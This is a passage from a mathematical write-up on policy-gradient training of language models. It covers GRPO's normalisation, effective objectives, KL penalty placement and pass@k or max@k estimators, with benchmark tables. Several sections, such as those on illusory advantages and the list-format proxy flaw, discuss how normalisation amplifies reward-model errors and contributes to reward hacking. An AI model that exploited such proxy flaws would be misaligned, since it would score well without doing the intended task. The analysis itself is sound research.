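| Proxy trained only on the policy's outputs | 66% | 0.630 |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. Across the rewards tested, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83. But with longer training, the proxies' advantage faded, and the true reward levelled off sooner or fell. High reward variance helps a policy improve quickly, but with an inaccurate proxy it also speeds up overoptimisation.

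A developer can offset a uniformly small reward scale by raising the learning rate. Saturation is harder to offset because it shrinks some reward gaps far more than others. It practically stopped training in *SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators using a discriminator's score. When the discriminator became very confident, its sigmoid output was close to 0 or 1 for most videos, and the advantages within each group shrank towards zero. The method uses the discriminator's raw log-odds instead and clips the advantages.

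*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a discriminator that distinguishes human demonstrations from a language model's outputs. It favours using the discriminator's bounded probability as the reward over its unbounded log-odds. This choice also changes the objective. With an ideal discriminator, log-odds rewards minimise the KL divergence between the policy and the human distribution, while probability rewards minimise the Vincze–Le Cam divergence between them.

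Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model can work well for one policy and give another almost no training signal. With a fixed reference, the signal can also fade within a single training run, because as the policy improves, most of its outputs beat the initial model's responses and their rewards bunch together near the upper limit. Raising the reference would restore the signal, but if the reference follows the policy's average score, exploits that raise the average also raise the limit.

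## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

When a group's rewards are close together, subtracting their mean leaves small effective rewards. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which rescales them to a standard size. For right-or-wrong rewards, this division changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of its expected update. For graded rewards, it can also change the direction.

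### The arcsine objective

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, earning 1, and otherwise earns 0. These rewards have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If GRPO used these exact values instead of estimates from a group, its expected update would be

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\right]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

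The baseline identity removes the subtracted $p$, and the average of $R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is $\nabla p$. The denominator acts as a plain number because the software does not differentiate through it. The function of $p$ with the right slope is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p=2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This idealised GRPO therefore does gradient ascent on the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, whereas REINFORCE does so on the sum of $p$. The slope of each prompt's term is the weight that training gives to a small gain in $p$ on that prompt. The last column of the table shows this weight when GRPO estimates the mean and standard deviation from eight answers.

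| Success rate $p$ | Effective reward, correct | Effective reward, wrong | Weight, idealised | Weight, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 | 2.61 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 3.33 | 2.33 |

Raising the success rate on a hard prompt from 1% to 2% increases the idealised objective about four times as much as raising it on a medium prompt from 50% to 51%.

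A high weight at the extremes does not mean that very hard or very easy prompts get the largest updates. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, GRPO's update for that group is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong answers. The first factor is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the factor would be the square of this. In a group of eight, an even split has a factor of 0.5 and a single success has 0.33, compared with 0.25 and 0.11 without the division. Evenly split groups still get the largest updates, but their lead is smaller.

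This explains two descriptions of GRPO that seem to conflict. Bay and Yearick compare GRPO with training without the division, so they describe a bias towards very hard and very easy prompts. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, compare GRPO with a method whose updates barely depend on difficulty, so they describe a concentration on prompts of medium difficulty.

### Davis and Recht's theorem

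Davis and Recht derive the objective for real groups and for many other rules. Suppose the policy writes $M$ answers to a prompt, and an answer's effective reward depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the other $M-1$ answers are correct. If $s$ of the others are correct, let the effective reward be $b_s$ for a correct answer and $a_s$ for a wrong one. For a given $s$, subtracting $a_s$ from both values leaves the expected update unchanged, so that update is $(b_s-a_s)\nabla p$. Averaging over $s$, which has a binomial distribution, gives an expected update of $w_M(p)\,\nabla p$, where

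$$w_M(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{M-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{M-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{M-1-s}.$$

The weight $w_M$ depends only on $p$, so it is the slope of some function $h_M(p)$, which is the effective objective. $h_M$ increases with $p$ as long as correct answers receive more reward than wrong ones. This holds for a policy with any number of parameters.

With groups of two, GRPO gives both answers 0 if their rewards are equal, and otherwise gives the correct one +1 and the wrong one −1. Both differences $b_s-a_s$ are then 1, so $w_2(p)=(1-p)+p=1$, and GRPO maximises $p$ itself. In a group of $G$, the weight never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 2.65 for eight answers. GRPO therefore favours hard prompts much less than the arcsine formula suggests, unless groups are large. Implementations also add a constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that raising $\varepsilon$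 moves the objective towards $p$.

The same formula covers a common form of rejection sampling. The policy writes $M$ answers, and the trainer averages the log-probability gradients of the correct ones, skipping the prompt if there are none. Here $b_s=M/(s+1)$ and $a_s=0$, and the sum simplifies to

$$w_M(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}.$$

This is the slope of $\log p$ multiplied by the chance that at least one of the $M$ answers is correct. The objective approaches $\log p$ as $M$ grows. The variant described earlier, which keeps sampling until it has enough correct answers, has exactly $\log p$ as its objective.

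MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward. If groups with no correct answers produce no update, the formula shows that MaxRL with $M$ answers has the same objective as rejection sampling with $M-1$. MaxRL also directly lowers the probability of wrong answers, which affects the noise but not the objective.

The next table compares these methods. Its last two columns give the weight at $p=0.01$ divided by the weight at $p=0.5$, which shows how strongly each method favours a hard prompt over a medium one.

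| Method | Weight, very large group | Objective, very large group | Hard-to-medium ratio, very large group | Ratio, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO, Dr. GRPO | $1$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Mean subtracted, divided by the variance | $1/(p(1-p))$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 25 | 2.0 |
| Rejection sampling | $1/p$ | $\log p$ | 50 | 3.9 |
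| MaxRL | $1/p$ | $\log p$ | 50 | 3.4 |

Dr. GRPO removes both GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its division by answer length. Davis and Recht show that a developer who wants some other smooth objective $h$ can set $b_s-a_s=h'\big(s/(M-1)\big)$. The resulting objective approaches $h$, up to a constant, as $M$ grows.

The ratios for groups of eight are low because a hard prompt rarely produces a correct answer. At $p=0.01$, 92% of these groups contain none, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all wrong or all right. Using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that this happens in 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64.

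DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more. If the trainer resamples the same prompt until a group is not unanimous, the weight at small $p$ becomes proportional to $1/p$, as it is for $\log p$. If the replacements come from other prompts, the objective changes only by a constant factor, as Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompts Live on an Arc*. They also note that a curriculum changes the objective, because sampling some prompts more often than others multiplies their weights.

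### Does the choice of objective matter?

All these objectives have the same optimum if the policy is flexible enough to answer every question, so Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to $p$ itself. They compare this to choosing between hinge loss and logistic loss, two standard ways of training a classifier that have the same solution when a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly.

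For a limited model, the optimum can differ. Suppose the model cannot tell three questions apart. It uses method A with probability $u$ and method B otherwise. Method A solves two of the questions, and method B solves only the third. The three objectives are then:

- for $p$, the sum is $2u+(1-u)=1+u$, which is highest at $u=1$;
- for $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, the sum is $\pi+2\arcsin\sqrt u$, which is also highest at $u=1$;
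- for $\log p$, the sum is $2\log u+\log(1-u)$, which is highest at $u=2/3$.

Training on $p$ or its arcsine transform abandons the third question and reaches an average success rate of 67%. Training on $\log p$ keeps some success on every question, but the average falls to 56%.

Training on many prompts also stops long before every success rate reaches 1. Liu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on five tasks, with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The table shows average accuracy over 16 answers per question.

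| Task | Test questions | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 210 | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Physics | 80 | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| Biology | 50 | 58.9% | 53.2% |
| Materials science | 94 | 69.8% | 73.3% |
| Tool use | 68 | 67.3% | 63.5% |
| Average of the tasks | – | 65.8% | 64.6% |

Liu and colleagues take the higher average as support for the division, but dividing did worse on two of the five tasks. Some of the test sets are also small, and the 5.7-point gap in biology corresponds to about three questions.

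Their clearer evidence comes from self-distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions it makes after seeing feedback. They multiplied each question's loss by a function of its success rate $p$. Weighting by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the size of GRPO's updates, gave an average accuracy of 74.8%. Weighting by $p(1-p)$, the size of the updates without dividing by the standard deviation, gave 71.3%, and equal weights gave 71.6%. The $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ weighting beat $p(1-p)$ on all five tasks. Self-distillation has a different loss from GRPO, so these results show that question weighting can matter but not which weighting GRPO should use.

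Decugis and colleagues tested a stronger preference for hard prompts on 25,000 programming problems. Their baseline subtracts the mean reward without dividing. One alternative also multiplies each advantage by the group's failure rate, which gives a weight of about $1-p$ and an objective of $p-p^2/2$, which is half of pass@2. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's single-answer accuracy from 37.4% to 40.3% but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.0% to 61.2%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, which was not part of the training, the larger model's accuracy was 41.2% with the alternative and 58.4% with the baseline.

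Objectives with the same optimum can therefore lead to very different models in practice. No single weighting was best for both models. Weighting hard prompts more also increases the influence of any checker errors on them.

Bay and Yearick examined learning speed in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with its own single-parameter policy. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the prompts that were initially hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. At equal learning rates, GRPO's updates are at least twice as large for every group, so the larger steps may explain some of this gap. The prompts also don't compete with each other in the simulation, because they share no parameters.

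### Graded rewards change the direction

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards and groups of any size, the expected update for a prompt always points along $\nabla p$. It also shows that this does not hold for graded rewards. In a group of two with rewards $r_1>r_2$, each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation are both $(r_1-r_2)/2$. The effective rewards are therefore +1 and −1, however large or small the difference.

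In the paper's counterexample, a policy chooses each of three actions with probability 1/3, and the rewards for the actions are 0, 1 and 3. The table shows the expected update to each action's softmax score.

| Action's reward | Ordinary policy gradient | Normalised, groups of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4/9 | −2/9 |
| 1 | −1/9 | 0 |
| 3 | 5/9 | 2/9 |

The middle action's reward is below the average of 4/3, so the ordinary gradient lowers its score. After normalisation, the gradient leaves that score unchanged, because the middle action wins as many comparisons as it loses. The two columns are therefore not positive multiples of each other.

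The two directions are only about 11° apart in this example, and both raise the average reward. With more uneven rewards, the normalised update can lower the average. Suppose rewards of 0, 1 and 100 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.78 and 0.02, for an average of 2.78. With groups of two, the expected changes in the scores are −0.16, 0.14 and 0.02. The action with reward 100 earns more than both others, but the policy samples it so rarely that its score rises much less than the middle action's. Its probability therefore falls, and so does the average reward. This is useful protection if the reward of 100 is a proxy error, but if the reward is accurate, training moves away from the best action.

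Larger groups reduce this problem because the estimated standard deviation approaches the prompt's true value, $\sigma$. The expected update then approaches $\nabla\mu/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average reward, and points in the right direction for that prompt. But there is generally no effective objective with this gradient, because one can exist only if $\mu$ determines $\sigma$, as it does for right-or-wrong rewards. With graded rewards, a policy that earns 0 or 1 equally often and one that earns 0.4 or 0.6 equally often both average 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1. The update therefore gives the same small gain in the average a weight of 2 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

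### Illusory advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation makes small reward differences count as much as large ones. Suppose four outputs score 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 under a reward model. Their effective rewards are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 1, 5, 5 and 9 would give the same values. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best output beats the worst 50.5% of the time in the first group and 99.97% of the time in the second.

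The paper that introduced Pref-GRPO, a training method for image generators, calls the inflated values in the first group *illusory advantages* and identifies them as a cause of reward hacking. The small differences mostly add noise if they are random, but they do more damage if they come from a consistent flaw in the proxy.

Suppose the proxy adds 0.02 to the score of any answer written as a list, half of the answers are lists, and format has no effect on quality. The next table shows the difference in average effective reward between lists and other answers in a large group.

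| Standard deviation of the quality scores | Advantage of lists without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

When a group's answers vary a lot in quality, the reward model's flaw has little influence. As the policy improves and its answers become similar in quality, dividing by the standard deviation makes the same flaw up to 100 times as influential. Without the division, the flaw's influence would stay constant. Normalisation can therefore contribute to overoptimisation late in training even if the reward model never changes.

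The division can also completely undo a saturating reward such as PAR. In a group of two, PAR's sigmoid gives nearly equal rewards to responses that score four and five points above the reference, but subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation still turns those rewards into −1 and +1.

A larger $\varepsilon$ in the denominator limits this amplification. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the highest effective reward falls from 1.41 to 0.09 in the group of nearly equal scores, but only to 1.37 in the group with scores from 1 to 9. The right $\varepsilon$ depends on the reward model's scale, which wouldn't matter if we divided by the standard deviation alone. Dr. GRPO avoids the amplification entirely, but prompts with a wide range of scores then have more influence than others.

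### A KL penalty inside the normalised reward

Putting the KL penalty in the reward works for REINFORCE, but with GRPO the penalty then enters the group's mean and standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by the penalty. Their standard deviation is then $\beta$ times that of the log-ratios, so dividing by it cancels $\beta$.

Suppose four correct answers have log-ratios of 8, 10, 10 and 12, and $\beta=0.001$. Their penalised rewards are 0.992, 0.990, 0.990 and 0.988. After normalisation, the effective rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although the penalty should contribute only 0.002, 0, 0 and −0.002. This makes the penalty about 700 times too strong, and reducing $\beta$ would not help. The same happens when every answer is wrong. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the distortion is milder but varies with the spread of the rewards.

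*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* explains the problem through the objective. The intended objective for a prompt is $\ell(p)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, where $\ell(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The gradient of the reward term includes the factor $\ell'(p)=1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, but the gradient of the KL penalty does not. Normalising the combined reward rescales both terms, which matches the intended objective only if $\ell$ is linear, as it is for REINFORCE.

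The paper's method normalises only the checker's reward and then subtracts the penalty. The amount subtracted from each token's advantage is $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer, because an early token influences which later tokens the policy writes. The researchers compared this with other placements of the penalty on three Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. Training collapsed on all three when the penalty was included in the reward before normalisation. The new method had the highest pass@16 on all six maths benchmarks for the largest model, but results were mixed for the other two. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO's usual penalty in the loss did better on both AIME benchmarks, with 46.5% against 41.1% on AIME 2024.

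The collapses fit the theory, but they do not show how much came from unanimous groups and how much from the distortion in mixed groups. Logging the effective rewards of unanimous groups would help separate the two effects.

### Several rewards in one group

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. Normalising the total in GRPO can erase some differences between answers. In a group of two where one answer meets neither requirement, the other gets an effective reward of +1 whether it meets one requirement or both. The component with the largest spread can also dominate. If half of the answers are correct and an independent reward-model score with a standard deviation of 4 is added, being correct raises an answer's effective reward by only about 0.25.

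Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group before combining them. Simply adding the normalised rewards in the group of two gives the better answer +1 for meeting one requirement and +2 for meeting both. In the other example, correctness is worth 2 whatever the scale of the reward-model score.

But separate normalisation can make illusory advantages worse. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and a separate style reward gives 0.02 to a random half of them. When GRPO normalises the total, being correct adds 2 to an answer's advantage and having the favoured style adds 0.04. With separate normalisation each adds 2, so a wrong answer with the favoured style gets the same advantage as a correct one without it. A developer who wants style to matter less has to apply the smaller weight after normalising, because the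 division cancels any weight applied before it.

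## Rewarding the best of several samples: pass@k, max@k and non-centred rewards

A developer who plans to sample several answers and keep the best one can train for that use directly, with pass@k as the objective for right-or-wrong rewards and max@k for graded ones. To optimise either, the training code replaces each output's reward with an effective reward that also depends on the other rewards in the batch. The best-known formulas give the right gradient on average but leave a positive offset in the effective rewards, which later work removes.

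### What these objectives favour

If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Training on pass@k weights each prompt by the slope of this function, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k=4$, the weight is 2.05 at $p=0.2$ and 0.03 at $p=0.8$, so the harder prompt counts 64 times as much as the easier one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, explain why the weight falls as $p$ rises. A policy that is right half the time already has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and making its correct answers even more likely would take probability away from alternatives that might be worth exploring.

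With graded rewards, max@k favours riskier policies. The earlier policy that always earns 5 has a higher average reward than the erratic one that earns 0 or 9. But the best of two samples from the erratic policy is 9 three-quarters of the time, so its max@2 is 6.75, compared with 5 for the steady policy.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a continuous example. A policy draws a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the number's square if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. As $k$ grows, the mean that maximises the expected best reward among $k$ samples moves closer to 1, because more samples can overshoot 1 and earn nothing as long as one lands just below it.

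### From groups of samples to effective rewards

The simplest way to train for pass@k is to draw $k$ outputs and give all of them a reward of 1 if any is correct. This gives the right gradient on average, but wrong outputs get full credit whenever another of the $k$ outputs is correct. Zhang and colleagues call this *hitchhiking* and blame it for slow learning.

Drawing more than $k$ outputs reduces the noise. Suppose $c$ of $n$ outputs are correct. A random group of $k$ of them contains no correct answer with probability $\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom nk$, so the standard unbiased estimate of pass@k is

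$$\hat\rho(n,c,k)=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom nk.$$

Walder and Karkhanis extend the same averaging to the gradient. Each group of $k$ outputs gives a gradient estimate equal to the group's reward (0 or 1) times the sum of its members' log-probability gradients. Averaging these estimates over all groups gives each output an effective reward equal to the number of successful groups that contain it, divided by the total number of groups.

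Every group that contains a correct output is successful, and a share $k/n$ of all groups contain any given output. A group that contains a wrong output is successful only if at least one of its other $k-1$ members is correct. The effective rewards are therefore

$$r_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac kn & \text{if output } i \text{ is correct,}\\[2mm] \dfrac kn\,\hat\rho(n-1,c,k-1) & \text{if output } i \text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

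With four samples, one of them correct, and $k=2$, there are six pairs, and three of them succeed. The correct answer belongs to all three, so its effective reward is $3/6=1/2$. Each wrong answer belongs to one successful pair and gets $1/6$. The update therefore raises the log-probability of all four answers, including the three wrong ones.

Giving credit to wrong answers does not bias the gradient. A wrong answer's credit depends only on the other samples, and a correct answer in its place would have received the same credit plus an extra amount. The shared credit is therefore a constant offset given the other samples, and by the baseline identity it adds nothing to the expected gradient.

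### Graded rewards

For max@k, sort the rewards so that $g_1\le g_2\le\dots\le g_n$. The output in position $i$ is the best member of $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ groups, since its $k-1$ companions must all rank below it. The estimate of max@k is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\binom nk}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,g_i.$$

An output's effective reward is the sum of the best rewards in all the groups that contain it, divided by the total number of groups. For $k\ge2$,

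$$s_i=\frac{1}{\binom nk}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1}g_i+\sum_{j>i}\binom{j-2}{k-2}g_j\right].$$

The first term covers groups in which the output is the best member. The second covers groups in which a higher-ranked output $j$ is the best. The remaining $k-2$ members then come from the $j-2$ other outputs ranked below $j$.

With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 6 and $k=2$, the effective rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1.67 and 3. The outputs that earned 0 and 1 get the same value, as the $k$ lowest-ranked outputs always do. Training for max@k therefore cannot teach the model which of these outputs are better.

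All four effective rewards are positive, so their average is above zero. Such an offset can arise even when the original rewards average zero. Walder and Karkhanis drew 32 rewards evenly from between −0.5 and 0.5 and found that the offset in the transformed rewards grew with $k$.

### Expected improvement

The shared part of the credit can be subtracted. For each group that contains output $i$, take the best reward in the group and subtract the best reward among the other $k-1$ members, $S$. The difference is

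$$\max\Big(r_i,\max_{j\in S}r_j\Big)-\max_{j\in S}r_j=\max\Big(r_i-\max_{j\in S}r_j,\;0\Big).$$

Averaging this over all choices of $S$ gives the output's *expected improvement*, the amount it adds on average to the best of $k-1$ other samples. Walder and Karkhanis multiply it by $k/n$ to get the weights in their main reduced-variance method. The subtracted quantity does not involve output $i$, so the gradient stays unbiased. Zhang and colleagues derive the same weights from the probability that an output is the best of $k$.

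In the four-sample example, the correct answer's reward is 1 higher than any other sample's, and a wrong answer never improves on another sample. The expected improvements, without the common factor $k/n=1/2$, are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the wrong answers no longer get any credit.

Adding a sample to a group cannot lower the group's best reward, so the expected improvement is never negative. Its average is positive unless all outputs have the same reward, so these effective rewards are still non-centred. In the example, they average 1/4. Training reinforces successes without directly making any failure less likely, and such a positive offset can make the policy concentrate too early on outputs it happened to sample.

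### Three properties of an estimator

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- The gradient estimate is unbiased if the average update over many batches equals the gradient of max@k.
- The advantage has zero mean if an output's effective reward averages zero over many batches.
- The advantage is exactly centred if the effective rewards add up to zero in every single batch.

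Exact centring implies a zero mean, but not the reverse. For example, subtracting the policy's true success rate from right-or-wrong rewards gives advantages with zero mean, but their total is positive in a batch with more successes than expected. Neither property guarantees an unbiased gradient. Expected improvement has a zero mean but is not exactly centred.

A leave-one-out baseline like RLOO's, which here subtracts the mean expected improvement of the other outputs, centres every batch exactly but biases the gradient. The bias arises because the other outputs' expected improvements are computed by comparing them with a group that includes output $i$, whereas in RLOO the other outputs' rewards don't depend on output $i$. If output $i$ is correct, the other correct outputs improve on the group less often, so their expected improvements fall. This lowers the baseline for output $i$ and makes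 its advantage too large.

Takashiro and colleagues therefore remove output $i$ completely before calculating its baseline. For each other output $j$, they recalculate the expected improvement using rivals that exclude both $i$ and $j$, and then average the results. They call this a *leave-two-out* baseline and the resulting method MaxPO. MaxPO requires $k\le n-1$, since only $n-2$ rivals remain.

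The next table shows the result of each method for groups of four with $k=2$. Each cell lists the effective reward of a correct answer, then that of a wrong one, both without the common factor of 1/2.

| Correct answers in the group | Plain weights | Expected improvement | Minus leave-one-out average | Minus leave-two-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 1, −1/3 | 1, −1/3 |
| 2 | 1, 2/3 | 2/3, 0 | 4/9, −4/9 | 1/3, −1/3 |
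| 3 | 1, 1 | 1/3, 0 | 1/9, −1/3 | 0, 0 |

With one correct answer out of four, both averages turn the expected improvement into 1 for the correct answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. The methods differ only when two or more answers are correct. If three are correct, every pair contains a correct answer, so the leave-two-out method makes no update, while the leave-one-out method still pushes the policy towards the correct answers.

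To calculate the bias exactly, let $s$ be the number of correct answers among the other three. For $s=0,1,2,3$, the gap between the effective rewards of a correct and a wrong answer is 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 with leave-two-out, and 1, 7/9, 5/9 and 1/3 with leave-one-out. For a prompt with success rate $p$, Davis and Recht's formula converts these gaps into weights of $1-p$ and $1-\tfrac23p$ respectively. The leave-two-out weight is proportional to the slope of pass@2, but the leave-one-out weight is proportional to the slope of pass@1 plus pass@2, so the leave-one-out average changes the objective. At a success rate of 90%, leave-one-out gives a prompt four times the weight that pass@2 would.

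### Groups with and without an output

Takashiro and colleagues prove that the leave-two-out value of output $i$, which is its expected improvement minus the leave-two-out baseline, simplifies to $u_i-v_i$. Here $u_i$ is the average best reward over all groups of $k$ outputs that contain output $i$, and $v_i$ is the average best reward over all groups of $k$ that do not.

In the example with one correct answer, every pair containing the correct answer succeeds and no other pair does, so its value is $1-0=1$. For a wrong answer, one of the three pairs containing it succeeds and two of the three pairs without it succeed, so its value is $1/3-2/3=-1/3$. For the graded rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 6, the values are −5/3, −5/3, −1 and 13/3.

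A counting argument shows that the values always add up to zero. When the $u_i$ are added up, each group's best reward appears $k$ times, once for each member. When the $v_i$ are added up, it appears $n-k$ times, once for each output outside the group. Dividing by the number of groups in each average gives the two totals the same coefficient:

$$\frac{k}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}=\frac{n-k}{\binom{n-1}{k}}.$$

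Subtracting the ordinary batch mean is safe only when the code subtracts it from the plain weights rather than from the expected improvements. The result is then $u_i-v_i$ times a constant. Takashiro and colleagues use this to show that seemingly unrelated methods by Zhipeng Chen and colleagues and by Bagirov and colleagues follow the same direction as their own, apart from a further division by a standard deviation.

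Centring does not always reduce the variance. In the one-parameter example with $p=0.2$, $n=4$ and $k=2$, all three unbiased methods have an average update of 0.256, but the variance is 0.075 with the plain weights, 0.048 with expected improvement and 0.054 with leave-two-out. The baseline is a noisy estimate when the group is this small.

Takashiro and colleagues found a clearer benefit in simulated choices among 10 to 1,000 actions with random rewards. The leave-two-out baseline reduced variance more as the number of actions grew, and it helped most when $k$ was moderate relative to the batch of eight. They also confirmed that the leave-one-out average is biased. Averaging over more batches left its error about the same but kept reducing the errors of the two unbiased methods.

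### Experiments with pass@k training

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, drawing 16 samples per problem and using expected improvement as the effective reward. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over three runs. The last row gives results for an earlier method by Tang and colleagues, which requires $k$ to equal the number of samples.

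| Objective in training | Gemma2-9B pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | Llama3.1-8B pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
| pass@2 | 21.5 | 32.9 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| pass@4 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| pass@8 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 56.3 | 61.9 |
| pass@16 | 19.5 | 31.2 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 58.6 |

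On both models, training for pass@1 gave the best pass@1 and training for pass@4 gave the best pass@4. In the last row, however, training for pass@16 gave a lower pass@16 than training for pass@8. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to noise, because with $k=n$ there is only one group to average over. On the smaller Gemma2-2B, training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 also raised pass@16, from 35.0% to 40.7%, and lowered pass@1, from 15.9% to 14.2%.

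They used the graded version on programming problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests a program passed. Gemma2-9B's pass@16 on the HumanEval benchmark rose from 61.0% to 71.9% with $k=8$, while its pass@1 fell by two percentage points.

In one experiment, training with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switching to $k=1$ avoided the loss in pass@1. The final model matched an ordinarily trained one on pass@1 and had higher pass@k for every larger $k$.

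ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that are very hard for these models. On an easy subset of it, pass@k training also improved pass@1. With ordinary training, Gemma2-9B solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once, and its pass@1 on new puzzles was 2%. Pass@k training with $k=8$ raised these figures to 84% and 27%. Walder and Karkhanis suggest that pass@k training explores better.

The objective cannot fully explain the early progress. While every success rate is close to zero, the gradient of pass@8 is almost exactly eight times that of pass@1, in the same direction. The difference probably comes from later in training, when pass@8 stops rewarding puzzles that have become easy, or from the scale and noise of the updates.

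### Experiments with centred rewards

Takashiro and colleagues tested the effect of centring by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct once with expected improvement alone and once with the leave-two-out baseline. They used eight samples per problem and $k=2$. The table shows average accuracy (%) over five maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | Llama pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
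|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.7 | 55.4 | 69.3 | 22.4 | 42.9 | 62.1 |
| Expected improvement | 37.2 | 55.1 | 70.6 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| With leave-two-out baseline | 39.9 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 65.0 |

The baseline raised pass@256 by 3.7 percentage points on Qwen and 1.5 on Llama, which are relative gains of 5.2% and 2.4%. It also closed most of the gap by which expected improvement trailed GRPO on pass@1. The baseline doesn't change the objective, so these gains come from better optimisation rather than a different trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k.

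At the end of training on Llama, gradient variance was an estimated 77.4% lower with the baseline. The estimate uses the running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps of each gradient and its square, because measuring the variance directly would take too much compute. Raising $k$ from 2 to 4 lowered pass@1 and raised pass@256 on both models.

### Advantage shaping as a surrogate reward

Zhipeng Chen and colleagues did not start from the gradient of pass@k. They modified GRPO's advantages so that they measured success by groups of $k$ instead of single answers, and kept the division by a standard deviation. Adjusting the advantages directly in this way is called *advantage shaping*. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that when the number of samples is much larger than $k$, this method climbs

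$$\frac2k\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}.$$

GRPO's arcsine objective is the special case $k=1$. The transformation still peaks at a success rate of 1, but it weakens the preference for hard prompts. With $k=4$, a prompt with a success rate of $p=0.2$ gets about 5 times the weight of one with $p=0.8$, compared with 64 times under pass@4 itself.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues also give a recipe for going in the other direction. Choose a *surrogate reward* $F(p)$, an increasing function of the success rate, and let $\hat p$ be the share of correct answers in the group. The effective reward of an answer with reward $r$ is then

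$$F'(\hat p)\,(r-\hat p).$$

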